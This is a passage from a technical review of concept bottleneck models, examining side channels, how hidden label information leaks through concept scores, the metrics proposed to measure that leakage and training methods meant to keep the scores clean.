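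When they trained with only some of the concepts, this second mode was about as accurate as a model without a side channel, while the full model matched a jointly trained soft CBM. These results don't establish their conclusion that the side channel captures precisely the information missing from the concepts. If the latent concepts also repeated some of the named ones, the small network could guess the repeated part, and the accuracy would be the same.

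### A correction fitted afterwards

The hybrid post-hoc CBM gives the concepts a clearer priority. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) first build an ordinary post-hoc CBM, fitting its linear head with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero. They then freeze the concept scores and the head before fitting a second linear layer, which maps the image's embedding directly to the classes and adds its output to the concept model's class scores. This second layer is the side channel, and it learns to correct the concept model's remaining errors.

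The table gives their results, averaged over ten runs. COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes. Its measure, mean average precision, is high when a model ranks images that contain an object above those that do not. HAM10000 and ISIC contain photographs of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | With correction | Share of gap recovered |
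|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 93% |
| CUB | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 92% |
| HAM10000 | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 94% |
| ISIC | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 76% |

On CIFAR-100, the model that uses only the concepts scores 18 points below the original network, and adding the correction narrows the gap to 2. The paper describes the eight-concept models as matching the original network on both skin datasets. That is fair for HAM10000, but on ISIC the concept model scores 0.085 lower. The ISIC gain from the correction is also uncertain, since its standard error (0.056) is almost as large as the gain (0.065).

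A recovery of this kind is possible with any concepts at all. Let h be the embedding (the previous section called it z), C the concept vectors and W the weights of the frozen head, and leave out the constants. The concept model's totals are WCh. If the original classifier is a linear layer with weights V, its totals are Vh. A correction with weights V − WC then gives

WCh + (V − WC)h = Vh

The corrected model can therefore reproduce the original classifier exactly, even if the concepts are nonsense. On four of the six datasets (both CIFARs, COCO-Stuff and ISIC), the original classifier was a linear layer of this kind. The small remaining gaps may come from training, which penalised large correction weights and stopped after ten passes through the data.

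Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own results fit this. They repeated three of their experiments with concepts taken from a database of general knowledge and embedded by CLIP. On CIFAR-100, these concepts raised the concept model's accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%, but with the correction the two versions scored 68.0% and 69.1%. The correction shrank the gap between the concept lists from eight points to about one, so it is hard to tell from the corrected accuracy which list was better.

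Freezing the concept model is useful because anyone can then remove the correction and see how well the concepts do alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the correction changed answers mainly where the concept model's predictions were uncertain, and that on the two CIFAR datasets the changes fixed mistakes. They add that the correction may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

A person sees the same list of concept weights with or without the correction. For a malignant lesion, the largest weights belong to features that dermatologists also use, such as irregular streaks. But a concept's net effect can differ from its listed weight, because the correction may add to that effect or cancel it. In one experiment, every training photograph of a given object, such as a table, also contained a second object, such as a dog, that was absent from the test photographs. Removing the misleading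 concept and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy on the affected class by 9.3 points without the correction and 5.8 points with it. The paper suggests that the correction may still carry information about the dog. However, when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the gains were nearly equal (9.9 points without the correction and 9.4 with it), so the correction does not always weaken such edits.

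### Two vectors for each concept

In a concept embedding model, the side channel has no separate place in the layout. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give each concept i two vectors, vᵢ⁺ for when it is present and vᵢ⁻ for when it is absent, and the network computes both from the image. It also computes a probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and uses it to mix the two:

vᵢ = pᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ⁻

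The head receives every concept's mixed vector. In Debot and Marra's terms, the probabilities are c and the pairs of vectors are z. A person corrects a concept by setting pᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors but does not control what that vector contains.

Suppose the concept "red wing" has two vectors, (1, t) for red and (−1, t) for not red, where t describes the tail. With pᵢ = 0.9, the mixture is (0.8, t). With pᵢ set to 1 by hand, it is (1, t). The first entry changes with pᵢ, but t reaches the head unchanged for any value of pᵢ, so rounding the probabilities would not block it.

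The model learns the concepts and the answer together, with a weight on the concept error. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add a step called RandInt, which replaces each pᵢ with the true value a quarter of the time during training. When it does, the error on the answer changes only the vector that matches the true value. This teaches the head to respond when someone switches a concept, but the vectors can still carry other information.

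Some evidence suggests that side channels do carry information past the named concepts. One task was to sort the CelebA faces into 256 classes, with six named concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so their true values cannot separate all the classes. The concept embedding model was nevertheless about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. In the bird model, the vectors for "has white wings" formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each group, birds of the same species lay close together, so the vector for a single concept also held information about the species.

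Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues read these groupings as a sign of rich, meaningful representations. They argue that because concept labels supervise every vector, all the information flows through the concepts and the answer depends completely on them. Debot and Marra count the vectors as a side channel because no person has given their contents a meaning. The species clusters favour the second description. Training checks only whether a vector reveals that the wings are white, not what else it reveals. A person who inspects the model sees one probability per concept, as in an ordinary CBM, and cannot tell from that list that each concept sends the head a whole vector.

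### Choosing the rule

The side channel can be much narrower than a vector and still determine the answer. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes Concept Memory Reasoner, a model that stores a set of learned logic rules and applies one of them to the concepts. Each rule specifies whether each concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. A neural network uses the image to assign a probability to each rule, so z is only the index of the chosen rule.

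Suppose the model has two rules for species A. Rule 1 is "red wing and long beak", and rule 2 is "red wing and no long beak". All birds of species A and B have red wings and long beaks, so rule 1 gives "yes" for all of them and rule 2 gives "no". If the network picks rule 1 when it detects A's tail and rule 2 when it detects B's, the model separates the two species perfectly. The choice between two rules carries at most one bit, but one bit is enough to indicate whether a bird is species A.

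The model produces every answer by applying a rule to the concepts, but the concepts don't necessarily determine the answer. For a bird of species A, a person sees that the model chose the rule "red wing and long beak", that both concepts are present, and that the answer follows. All of this is true, but it leaves out the tail, which the model used to decide between A and B.

A related model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, writes a new rule for every image. Debot and Marra describe a case in which all five concepts are present and the model's rule requires all five, so it correctly gives "yes". A rule that required only the first two would have given the same answer, and so would the rule "always yes", which uses no concepts. The chosen rule does not explain why the network wrote it instead of one of the others.

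### A readable head is not enough

Debot and Marra distinguish two meanings of "interpretable". A model is *functionally interpretable* if a person can follow how the head gets from its inputs to the answer. Weighted sums, logic rules and small decision trees usually qualify, although this depends on the reader. A prediction is *representation interpretable* if it comes only from inputs that mean something to a person. They count only named concepts as such inputs, provided that their scores do not leak. The second property comes in degrees, since a model can depend on its side channel for some images and not others.

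A model can have the first property without the second. Consider a linear head that computes this total for species A:

total = 0 × red wing + 0 × long beak + 5 × u

Here u is one unnamed unit, which a neural network has learned to make high for species A and low for everything else. The head is completely transparent, since anyone can see that it answers "A" when u is high. But the reader doesn't learn why the bird is an A, because all of that reasoning happened inside the network that computed u. The zeros do at least show that the head does not use the concepts. Trained heads are rarely this clear. Debot and Marra trained a linear head to predict whether a celebrity is young, with about 85% accuracy, and many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units with labels such as "z11".

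Conversely, if the side channel always outputs the same value and the head is a large neural network, every prediction comes from the named concepts alone, but nobody can easily follow how the head combines them. A person can still check and correct every concept the prediction depends on.

Making the head more readable can also make the model rely more on its side channel. A linear head cannot learn the rule "red wing or long beak, but not both" from the two concepts alone, because no weighted sum with a single cut-off separates the cases. A side channel can supply two units, one for "red wing without long beak" and one for "long beak without red wing", which the head only has to add. Debot and Marra conclude that, on tasks of this kind, a model with a simple head must rely more on its side channel than one with a neural head to reach the same accuracy.

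## How is the hidden information measured?

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much unnamed information a model uses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the labels with 100% accuracy. The models differed only in λ, the training weight on the concepts, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Parisini and colleagues then gave each model's head the true concept values in place of the predicted scores. The first head did as well as a head trained on the true values, but the second did 67 points worse because it had learned to rely on other information in the scores.

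Some measures of hidden information compare what the concept scores contain with what the true concepts contain. Others block a path that information can take through the model and count how many answers change. Either kind can show no problem in a model that depends heavily on information its concepts don't name.

### Conditional leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* both define leakage as a conditional mutual information:

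I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

Here y is the label, c is the set of concept values, ĉ is the set of soft scores, and H is the remaining uncertainty. The difference is the number of bits of information about the label that the soft scores provide beyond the concept values.

In the migration example from the second section, a model has one concept, "red wing", and its four scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1) also encode whether the bird migrates. Wing colour doesn't help predict migration, so H(y|c) is 1 bit. The exact score determines whether the bird migrates, so H(y|ĉ,c) is 0. The conditional leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label.

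There is a general limit too. The model computes its scores from the input x, so the scores cannot add more about the label than the input itself does:

I(y;ĉ|c) ≤ I(y;x|c)

The right-hand side is the measure of incompleteness from the first section. If the true concepts determine the label, both sides are zero, whatever the scores contain. This is a serious limitation. One of Parisini and colleagues' experiments has two concepts, and the label is "yes" if at least one is present. The concept set is complete, so conditional leakage is zero. Yet in a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept. Conditional leakage is also zero for the bird data with 112 voted concepts, because those concepts determine the species.

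The result depends on the choice of c. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* uses the true concept values, while *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the hard representation of the concepts. If c stands for the model's rounded predictions, the result can be above zero even for a complete set of concepts, because those predictions contain mistakes and so no longer determine the label.

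### Estimating it with classifiers or trees

These entropies can't be calculated directly from the data because soft scores are continuous and almost no two images have exactly the same values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* therefore trains two classifiers, one to predict the label from c alone and the other to predict it from c and ĉ together. Each classifier's average cross-entropy error on test examples estimates the corresponding entropy.

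A classifier's average error is never below the true entropy in expectation, and it equals the entropy only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. The estimate therefore comes to

estimated leakage = true leakage + excess error of the classifier that sees only c − excess error of the classifier that sees c and ĉ

A poor classifier on the concepts alone makes leakage look too large, and a poor classifier on the scores makes it look too small. The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for the true leakage.

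An overconfident classifier can make the estimate miss most of the leakage. Suppose the second classifier gets 90% of the migration labels right. If it gives its answers a probability of 0.9, its average error is 0.47 bits and the estimated leakage is 0.53 bits. If it gives the same answers a probability of 0.999, the large penalty for the few wrong ones raises its average error to almost 1 bit, and the estimate drops to 0.002 bits. The paper corrects for this with temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence without changing its answers.

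The method was tested on generated data with 30 different levels of leakage. The estimate fell as leakage decreased in nearly all settings, most consistently with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest setting. The trend supports using the measure to rank models of the same kind, but it does not establish that a model with an estimate of 0.3 bits actually leaks that amount.

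The tree-based paper estimates the same quantity in a way that also shows where leakage occurs. It first trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, on hard concepts. Each leaf holds the examples that received the same answers. The method then lets each leaf split further, using the soft scores of the concepts on the path to it. The minimum number of examples per leaf stays the same, so any new split has to come from information that the hard values lacked. The information gain of the split, the drop in the average entropy of the labels, measures the leakage.

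In the migration example, half of the red-winged birds migrate, so a leaf that holds all of them has an entropy of 1 bit. Splitting the leaf at a soft score of 0.85 separates the two groups perfectly and gains the whole bit. However, a tree that keeps only informative splits would not have split on wing colour here, because the true wing colour doesn't help predict migration. The concept would then be missing from every path, and the method would not test its soft score. The method works best for concepts that are useful but not sufficient for predicting the label.

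### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues look at one concept at a time and separate two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the label. For concept i,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] ÷ H(y))

The first term in the brackets is the information the score carries about the label, and the second is the information the true value carries about it. Dividing by the label's entropy puts the result between 0 and 1. In the migration example, the score carries 1 bit, the true value carries none, and the label's entropy is 1 bit, so the CTL is 1, the maximum.

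Interconcept leakage (ICL) is extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) ÷ √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) ÷ √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The second term matters because real concepts often occur together, and a model that has learned this correctly should not count as leaking. Suppose "red wing" and "long beak" are unrelated in the data, but the four values of the "red wing" score now encode beak length instead of migration. The "long beak" score is either 0 or 1. The two scores then share 1 bit. The "red wing" score has an entropy of 2 bits and the "long beak" score has an entropy of 1 bit, so ICL is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

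A model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts, so they can make a large leak look small. If one of 112 scores revealed the species and the others leaked nothing, the average CTL would be below 0.01, although the head could predict every species from that one score. Parisini and colleagues also report the values for each concept, which would reveal such a leak.

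To find out whether the scores predict anything of practical importance, they compared them with an intervention score:

intervention score = accuracy of a new head trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts

A high value means that the model's own head can't work properly with clean concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is computed by training extra networks to predict each concept from the score of another. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and it was well above zero even for hard models, in which CTL and ICL stayed close to zero. Parisini and colleagues say that both of their measures systematically outperform it. Their figures support this for CTL, but ICL had a higher correlation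 than the older measure on only five of the eight datasets.

The intervention score is an imperfect standard because it can miss leakage. In the migration example, wing colour is useless for the task, so the model's head gets half the answers right when it receives the true wing colour, and so does any new head. The intervention score is therefore zero, even though all of the model's accuracy above chance came from leakage. Parisini and colleagues accept that good performance under intervention does not rule out leakage.

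### When concept errors cancel leakage

CTL subtracts one mutual information from another, and this makes it sensitive to mistakes in the concept predictions. The chain rule for mutual information shows why. The score and the true concept together carry a fixed amount of information about the label, and one can add it up in either order:

I(c;y) + I(y;ĉ|c) = I(ĉ;y) + I(y;c|ĉ)

Rearranging gives

I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y) = I(y;ĉ|c) − I(y;c|ĉ)

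The left-hand side is the difference that CTL uses. On the right, I(y;ĉ|c) is the conditional leakage for this one concept, and I(y;c|ĉ) is the information about the label that is in the true concept but missing from the score, for example because the predictor mistook brown wings for red ones. If the leakage equals the lost information, the difference is zero.

For example, suppose four equally common species differ in wing colour (red or not) and tail length (long or short). The only named concept is "red wing", and its true value supplies 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species. The model's score takes one of four values, as before, and encodes both wing colour and tail length, but it gets each wrong 11% of the time, independently. At that error rate, the score carries half a bit of information about each.

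| | Information about the species |
|---|---|
| True value of "red wing" | 1 bit |
| Score: wing colour | 0.5 bits |
| Score: tail length | 0.5 bits |
| Score: total | 1 bit |
| Difference used by CTL | 0 bits |
| Conditional leakage | 0.5 bits |

CTL detects no leakage, even though half of the score's information about the species concerns the tail. Nothing about the model would look suspicious, because its concept accuracy is 89%.

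The difference becomes negative when concept predictions are worse. Parisini and colleagues interpret negative values as poor concept learning and set them to zero. This interpretation is reasonable as a warning about the concepts, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that the score is free of leakage. Apart from estimation error, CTL is a lower bound on the share of the label's entropy that leaks through a given score. A high CTL is therefore more informative than a low one, and it makes sense to report concept accuracy alongside CTL.

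### Why many scores are hard to measure together

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that concept representations are usually continuous and high-dimensional, so researchers can only estimate these quantities or use proxies. The obvious estimation method, dividing each score into ranges and counting how often each label occurs in each range, doesn't work when there are many scores. With ten ranges per score, one score gives 10 cells and two give 100. The bird model's 112 scores give 10¹¹² cells, but the dataset has only 11,788 photographs, so almost every occupied cell would contain a single photograph and therefore a single label. The scores would then seem to determine the species perfectly, even if they were random noise.

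Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which works with distances between neighbouring data points and needs no fixed cells. It assumes that neighbours are similar enough to describe the data around a point, which becomes doubtful with many dimensions. If 11,788 points were spread evenly over 112 scores, a cube large enough to hold one of them on average would have to cover 92% of the range of every score. Neighbours could then differ widely on almost every score. Real scores are not spread evenly, and scores for related concepts rise and fall together, so the problem is less severe in practice, to a degree that depends on the model.

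Measuring one score at a time avoids most of this, but it misses information spread over several scores. Suppose half of the photographs have a bright background, which is unrelated to migration. Small differences in the "red wing" score record whether the background is bright. Small differences in the "long beak" score record whether the background is bright or the bird migrates, but not both. Neither score alone helps predict migration, so CTL is zero for both, but a head that combines them can predict it perfectly. Conditional leakage is measured over all the scores together, so it would detect this code if the classifier used to estimate it could learn the combination.

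Concept embedding models bring the difficulty back even for a single concept, since each concept passes the head a vector with many entries.

### Comparing classifiers directly

A simpler approach compares how well classifiers perform instead of estimating entropies. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the weakest concept and another to predict it from the concept's predicted scores, then repeat with the two weakest, the three weakest and so on. If the scores for nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label much better than the true values do, the scores must contain information about the label that the true values lack.

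The measure, LEAK, uses F1, which is high when a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. It averages the gaps in F1, counting negative gaps as zero, and divides by the most that the average gap could have been:

LEAK = average of max(0, F1 from scores − F1 from true values) ÷ (1 − average F1 from true values)

If the classifiers reach an F1 of 0.6 with the true values and 0.8 with the scores at every step, LEAK is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The classifiers are linear, so LEAK can miss codes that only a nonlinear head could use, and it would detect only part of the leak in the migration example. It also has the same weakness as CTL when the concept predictions are poor, because errors lower the F1 of the scores.

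Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a different measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They use "leakage" for decisions that relevant information does not support, so the measure concerns what the head uses. A head that relied on the true value of an irrelevant concept would have this problem, even if no score contained anything beyond its concept. They describe their metric as the first to directly quantify leakage in concept bottleneck models, although the tree-based paper had already proposed one in 2024.

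### Switching the side channel off

None of these measures says how much a model relies on a separate path around the concepts. Debot and Marra designed the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) for that purpose. They run the same model in two modes. In default mode, the side channel works as usual and its value z depends on the input. In bottleneck mode, they replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so the answer can depend on the image only through the concepts. SIS is the share of predictions that stay the same:

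SIS = share of inputs for which the default answer equals the bottleneck answer

A model that never needs its side channel has an SIS of 100%. Debot and Marra obtain p(z) either by averaging the side channel's output over the training data or by letting the model learn a fixed distribution.

One model in the first section's table of 400 birds used a side channel to distinguish species A from species B by their tails. Suppose its concept scores are clean. In default mode, it correctly identifies 98 of the 100 birds of each of these species and mistakes the other two for the other species. In bottleneck mode, it has to give all 200 birds the same answer, say A. This matches its default answer for 98 birds of species A and for the two birds of species B that it had mistaken for A. The 200 birds of species C and D get the same answers in both modes. The modes therefore agree on 300 of the 400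 birds, so SIS is 75%.

SIS measures agreement between the two modes, not accuracy. The two misidentified birds of species B count as independent of the side channel because the model gives the same wrong answer with and without it. SIS also does not measure changes in confidence. If disabling the side channel lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 0.95 to 0.55, SIS is unaffected because the answer stays the same.

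Compared with mutual information, SIS is easy to estimate, because it is just a proportion. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how far the proportion in a test set of n independent examples is likely to be from the true one:

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Debot and Marra give the example of a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 test cases and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The inequality does not support an interval that narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

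ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The margin is about 4.3 points in either direction, so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 test cases. Two models that score 60% and 63% on 1,000 cases may therefore not differ at all.

SIS cannot detect leakage within the concept scores, and Debot and Marra assume there is none. The model in the migration example has no side channel, so both modes are identical and SIS is 100%. This rates the model as perfectly interpretable, even though conditional leakage and CTL are both at their maximum.

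| Measure | Result in the migration example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional leakage | 1 bit | Leakage when the true concepts determine the label |
| CTL | 1 (the maximum) | Leakage offset by concept errors, or spread over several scores |
| Intervention score | 0 | Leakage when the true concepts are useless for the task |
| LEAK | Part of the leak | Codes that only a nonlinear head can use |
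| SIS | 100% | Any leakage inside the concept scores |

### A model with almost no leakage that ignores its concepts

The opposite mistake is to measure only a model's scores when its answers come from elsewhere. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. The task is to tell apart two types of fictional robot in generated pictures, where each robot is assembled from known body parts. Because a program draws every robot, the true concept values contain no annotation errors.

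Skirzyński and colleagues deliberately left a gap in one of their concept lists. Whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat helps to determine its type, but the list contains only six specific foot shapes that occur in the training pictures. In the test set, 40% of the robots have other foot shapes, so all six of these concepts are false for them. The researchers trained four kinds of model with this list and computed CTL and ICL for each. In a further test, they intervened on a model by rounding its own concept predictions to 0 or 1, which left its true-or-false answer for each concept unchanged. A loss of accuracy after rounding means that the model had been using something besides those answers.

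| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage figures come from a single training run. The last column covers only the robots chosen for intervention and averages over different numbers of corrected concepts.

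The energy-based model gets by far the lowest CTL and ICL scores, near zero, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. One term in the model links the label to the image, and another links the label to the concepts. In normal use, the first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01. During an intervention, the weights change to 0 and 3, and only then does the answer depend on the concepts. Since the label prediction normally hardly uses the concept scores, nothing pushes them to carry extra information about the label. Treating the direct link from the image as a side channel and disabling it would expose this, and the intervention weights do disable it. With three other concept lists, which were generated automatically, the model lost 40 to 45 points on the affected robots when the weights changed.

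The ordinary CBM's predictions, by contrast, carried more information about the label than the true concepts did, yet rounding them made no difference to its accuracy. CTL and conditional leakage measure the information in the scores, but the head may not use all of it. Skirzyński and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the concept embedding model. They trained a separate classifier on its vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet, and the classifier could tell pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy. The model's own head made little use of that information because the vectors encoded it differently from the way they encoded the feet seen in training.

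The test with a model's own answers responds to both leakage and a direct link from the image. It would expose the leak in the migration example, but it doesn't show which route the lost information took. In the concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM, an intervention replaces a concept's whole vector, not just its probability. Rounding also removes legitimate doubt, so even a model without leakage would be expected to lose some accuracy.

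## What does accuracy fall to when concept scores are kept clean?

The simplest way to keep a concept score clean is to round it to 0 or 1. But rounding discards genuine uncertainty about the concept along with any extra information hidden in the score, so the resulting drop in accuracy does not measure leakage alone.

### What rounding throws away

Of the four invented species in the first section, A and B have red wings and long beaks, and C has a long beak but no red wings. Suppose that in a batch of blurry photographs the beak is clearly long, and the model gives "red wing" a score of 0.6. The score is accurate, because 60% of these birds do have red wings, half of them A and half B. After rounding, the head receives "red wing, long beak" and can only guess between A and B, so it gets 30% of the photographs right. With the unrounded score, the probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and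 0.4 for C, so the head answers C and is right 40% of the time. The extra ten percentage points come from keeping the uncertainty about a named concept, and the head gets no information about the tail.

A model can use this uncertainty without using hidden codes. The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues treats each score as a probability. It draws 200 lists of 0s and 1s from these probabilities and averages the head's answers over them, which approximates

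p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|c), summed over all possible lists c

The two parts train independently, so in the migration example from the second section, the head learns that half of the birds migrate, whatever their wing colour. Its answer is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a score of 0.9, and also 0.5 for a score of 0.8. The score still contains the code, but the code no longer affects the answer.

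*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reaches a similar result with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The paper keeps dropout on at prediction time, runs the concept predictor repeatedly, rounds each score and averages the results. The rounded scores almost always agree in clear cases but vary in borderline ones.

In one artificial dataset, the concept cannot be determined for any point with one of the two labels. Rounding alone gave 51.9% accuracy, and averaging the rounded scores gave 95.2%. On the four clusters where only leakage could help, averaging rounded scores stayed at 49.7%. Averaging unrounded scores instead raised accuracy on those clusters to 83.7%, so the leakage had returned. Averaging rounded scores recovered less on a third dataset, where the concept was only slightly ambiguous. It raised accuracy from 48.6% to 59.5%,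 while ordinary soft scores reached 99.5%.

These results make the boundary between uncertainty and leakage look clearer than it is. In the blurry photographs, a score of 0.6 gives no further information about the species once the true wing colour is known. In the dataset with the undeterminable concept, the uncertainty itself helps predict the label, so it counts as leakage by the definition used here. The paper treats it as legitimate, and a person could at least understand "the wing was unclear" as a reason for an answer.

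The probabilistic CBM leaked the most in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment, so designing a model to represent uncertainty does not by itself keep its concept scores clean.

### Modelling how concepts depend on one another

Drawing each concept separately creates a new problem, because it can produce impossible combinations. Suppose every bird has either red or brown wings, and the model gives each colour a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the lists drawn will then contain both colours and another quarter will contain neither, so half describe impossible birds, which the head was not trained on.

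Havasi and colleagues solve this with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and takes the earlier values into account each time:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x,c₁) · p(c₃|x,c₁,c₂) · …

In the example, the model first draws a value for "red wing", which is 1 with probability 0.5. If the value is 1, "brown wing" gets probability 0, and if it is 0, "brown wing" gets probability 1. Every list now describes a possible bird. The model has gained accuracy only from using information about which named concepts occur together.

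A person's correction also has to affect concepts that come earlier in the order. Suppose someone sets "brown wing" to 1. The model draws its lists with that value fixed, then weights each list by the probability it would have given that value. A list with a red wing gets a weight of 0, because the model assigns a brown wing a probability of 0 there, and a list without a red wing gets a weight of 1. The correction therefore removes "red wing" as well.

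Havasi and colleagues tested this on the hospital early-warning scores and the birds, using complete concept sets for both. In the table, a concept prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: answer right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
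| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The hospital models all use the same kind of head, so their results are comparable. Models with hard concepts score 1.4 points lower than the best soft models, and modelling dependence between concepts more than recovers that loss. However, it increases the time for each pass through the training data from 27 to 173 seconds.

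The bird results are harder to compare because the soft models have a linear head and the hard models have a two-layer network. The hard model's lead over the independent soft model may come from its head. But the two hard models share a head design, and the autoregressive predictor improves accuracy by 2.2 points, to within a point of the best soft model.

This gain may also come from the voted bird labels, because they let a model get all 112 concepts right just by recognising the species. The autoregressive model gets them all right for 81.4% of the photographs, almost exactly its accuracy on the species. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, with these labels even a list of hard concepts can identify the species, so hard values do not keep class information out.

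*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) represents dependence between concepts with a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair varies together. The network can compute a new matrix for each image or learn one for the whole dataset. Computing one per image is more flexible, but a shared matrix gives people a single structure to inspect. According to the paper, the image-specific matrix can capture each class's pattern of concepts on the bird dataset, so the same caution applies.

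### Penalising extra information

A designer can penalize extra information during training instead of converting scores to 0 or 1. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that an ordinary CBM requires each score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. Their "minimal" CBM adds the requirement that each score contain only its concept.

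For each concept j, the network computes a score fⱼ(x), and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score has a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training then minimises

error on the answer + β × error on the concepts + γ × Σ ½(fⱼ(x) − targetⱼ)²

The last term penalises any difference between a score and the value its concept alone would give it. In its general form, it limits I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information the score Zⱼ contains about the image X beyond what the concept Cⱼ provides.

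The migration example shows why this can work when a large λ fails. Suppose a red-winged bird gets a score of 3 + a if it migrates and 3 − a if it does not, and the scores for other birds vary in the same way around −3. This code adds γa²/2 to the total error. Because of the noise, it can reduce the error on the answer by at most ½ ln(1 + a²), which is always less than a²/2. If γ is 1 or more, the code therefore adds more error than it removes, however small the differences in score are.

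Concept scores can still reflect genuine uncertainty under the penalty. If a blurry wing has probability p of being red, the expected penalty is smallest when the score is 3(2p − 1). This score is 3 for a wing that is certainly red and 0.6 for one with a 0.6 probability of being red.

Almudévar and colleagues compared several methods on five datasets. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to name an object's shape from pictures, and the concepts are other properties of the scene. For CIFAR-10, the bird dataset and the animal dataset AwA2, they kept only some of the available concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the size of γ.

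| Dataset | Unrestricted network | Ordinary CBM | Autoregressive CBM | Stochastic CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

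The result is clearest on the two shape datasets, where every model that predicts concepts gets them all right, so uncertainty about the concepts cannot explain the differences in accuracy. Hard concepts and the strong penalty are very different remedies but produce almost the same accuracy. About 70 of the ordinary CBM's 100 points of accuracy on Shapes3D must therefore come from leakage.

Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about attributes missing from the concept list. On Shapes3D these attributes were the floor and wall colours, and the weak penalty lowered this reduction from 18.1% to 2.5%. The model looks nearly clean by this measure, and its scores still kept enough information for the head to name the shape correctly every time.

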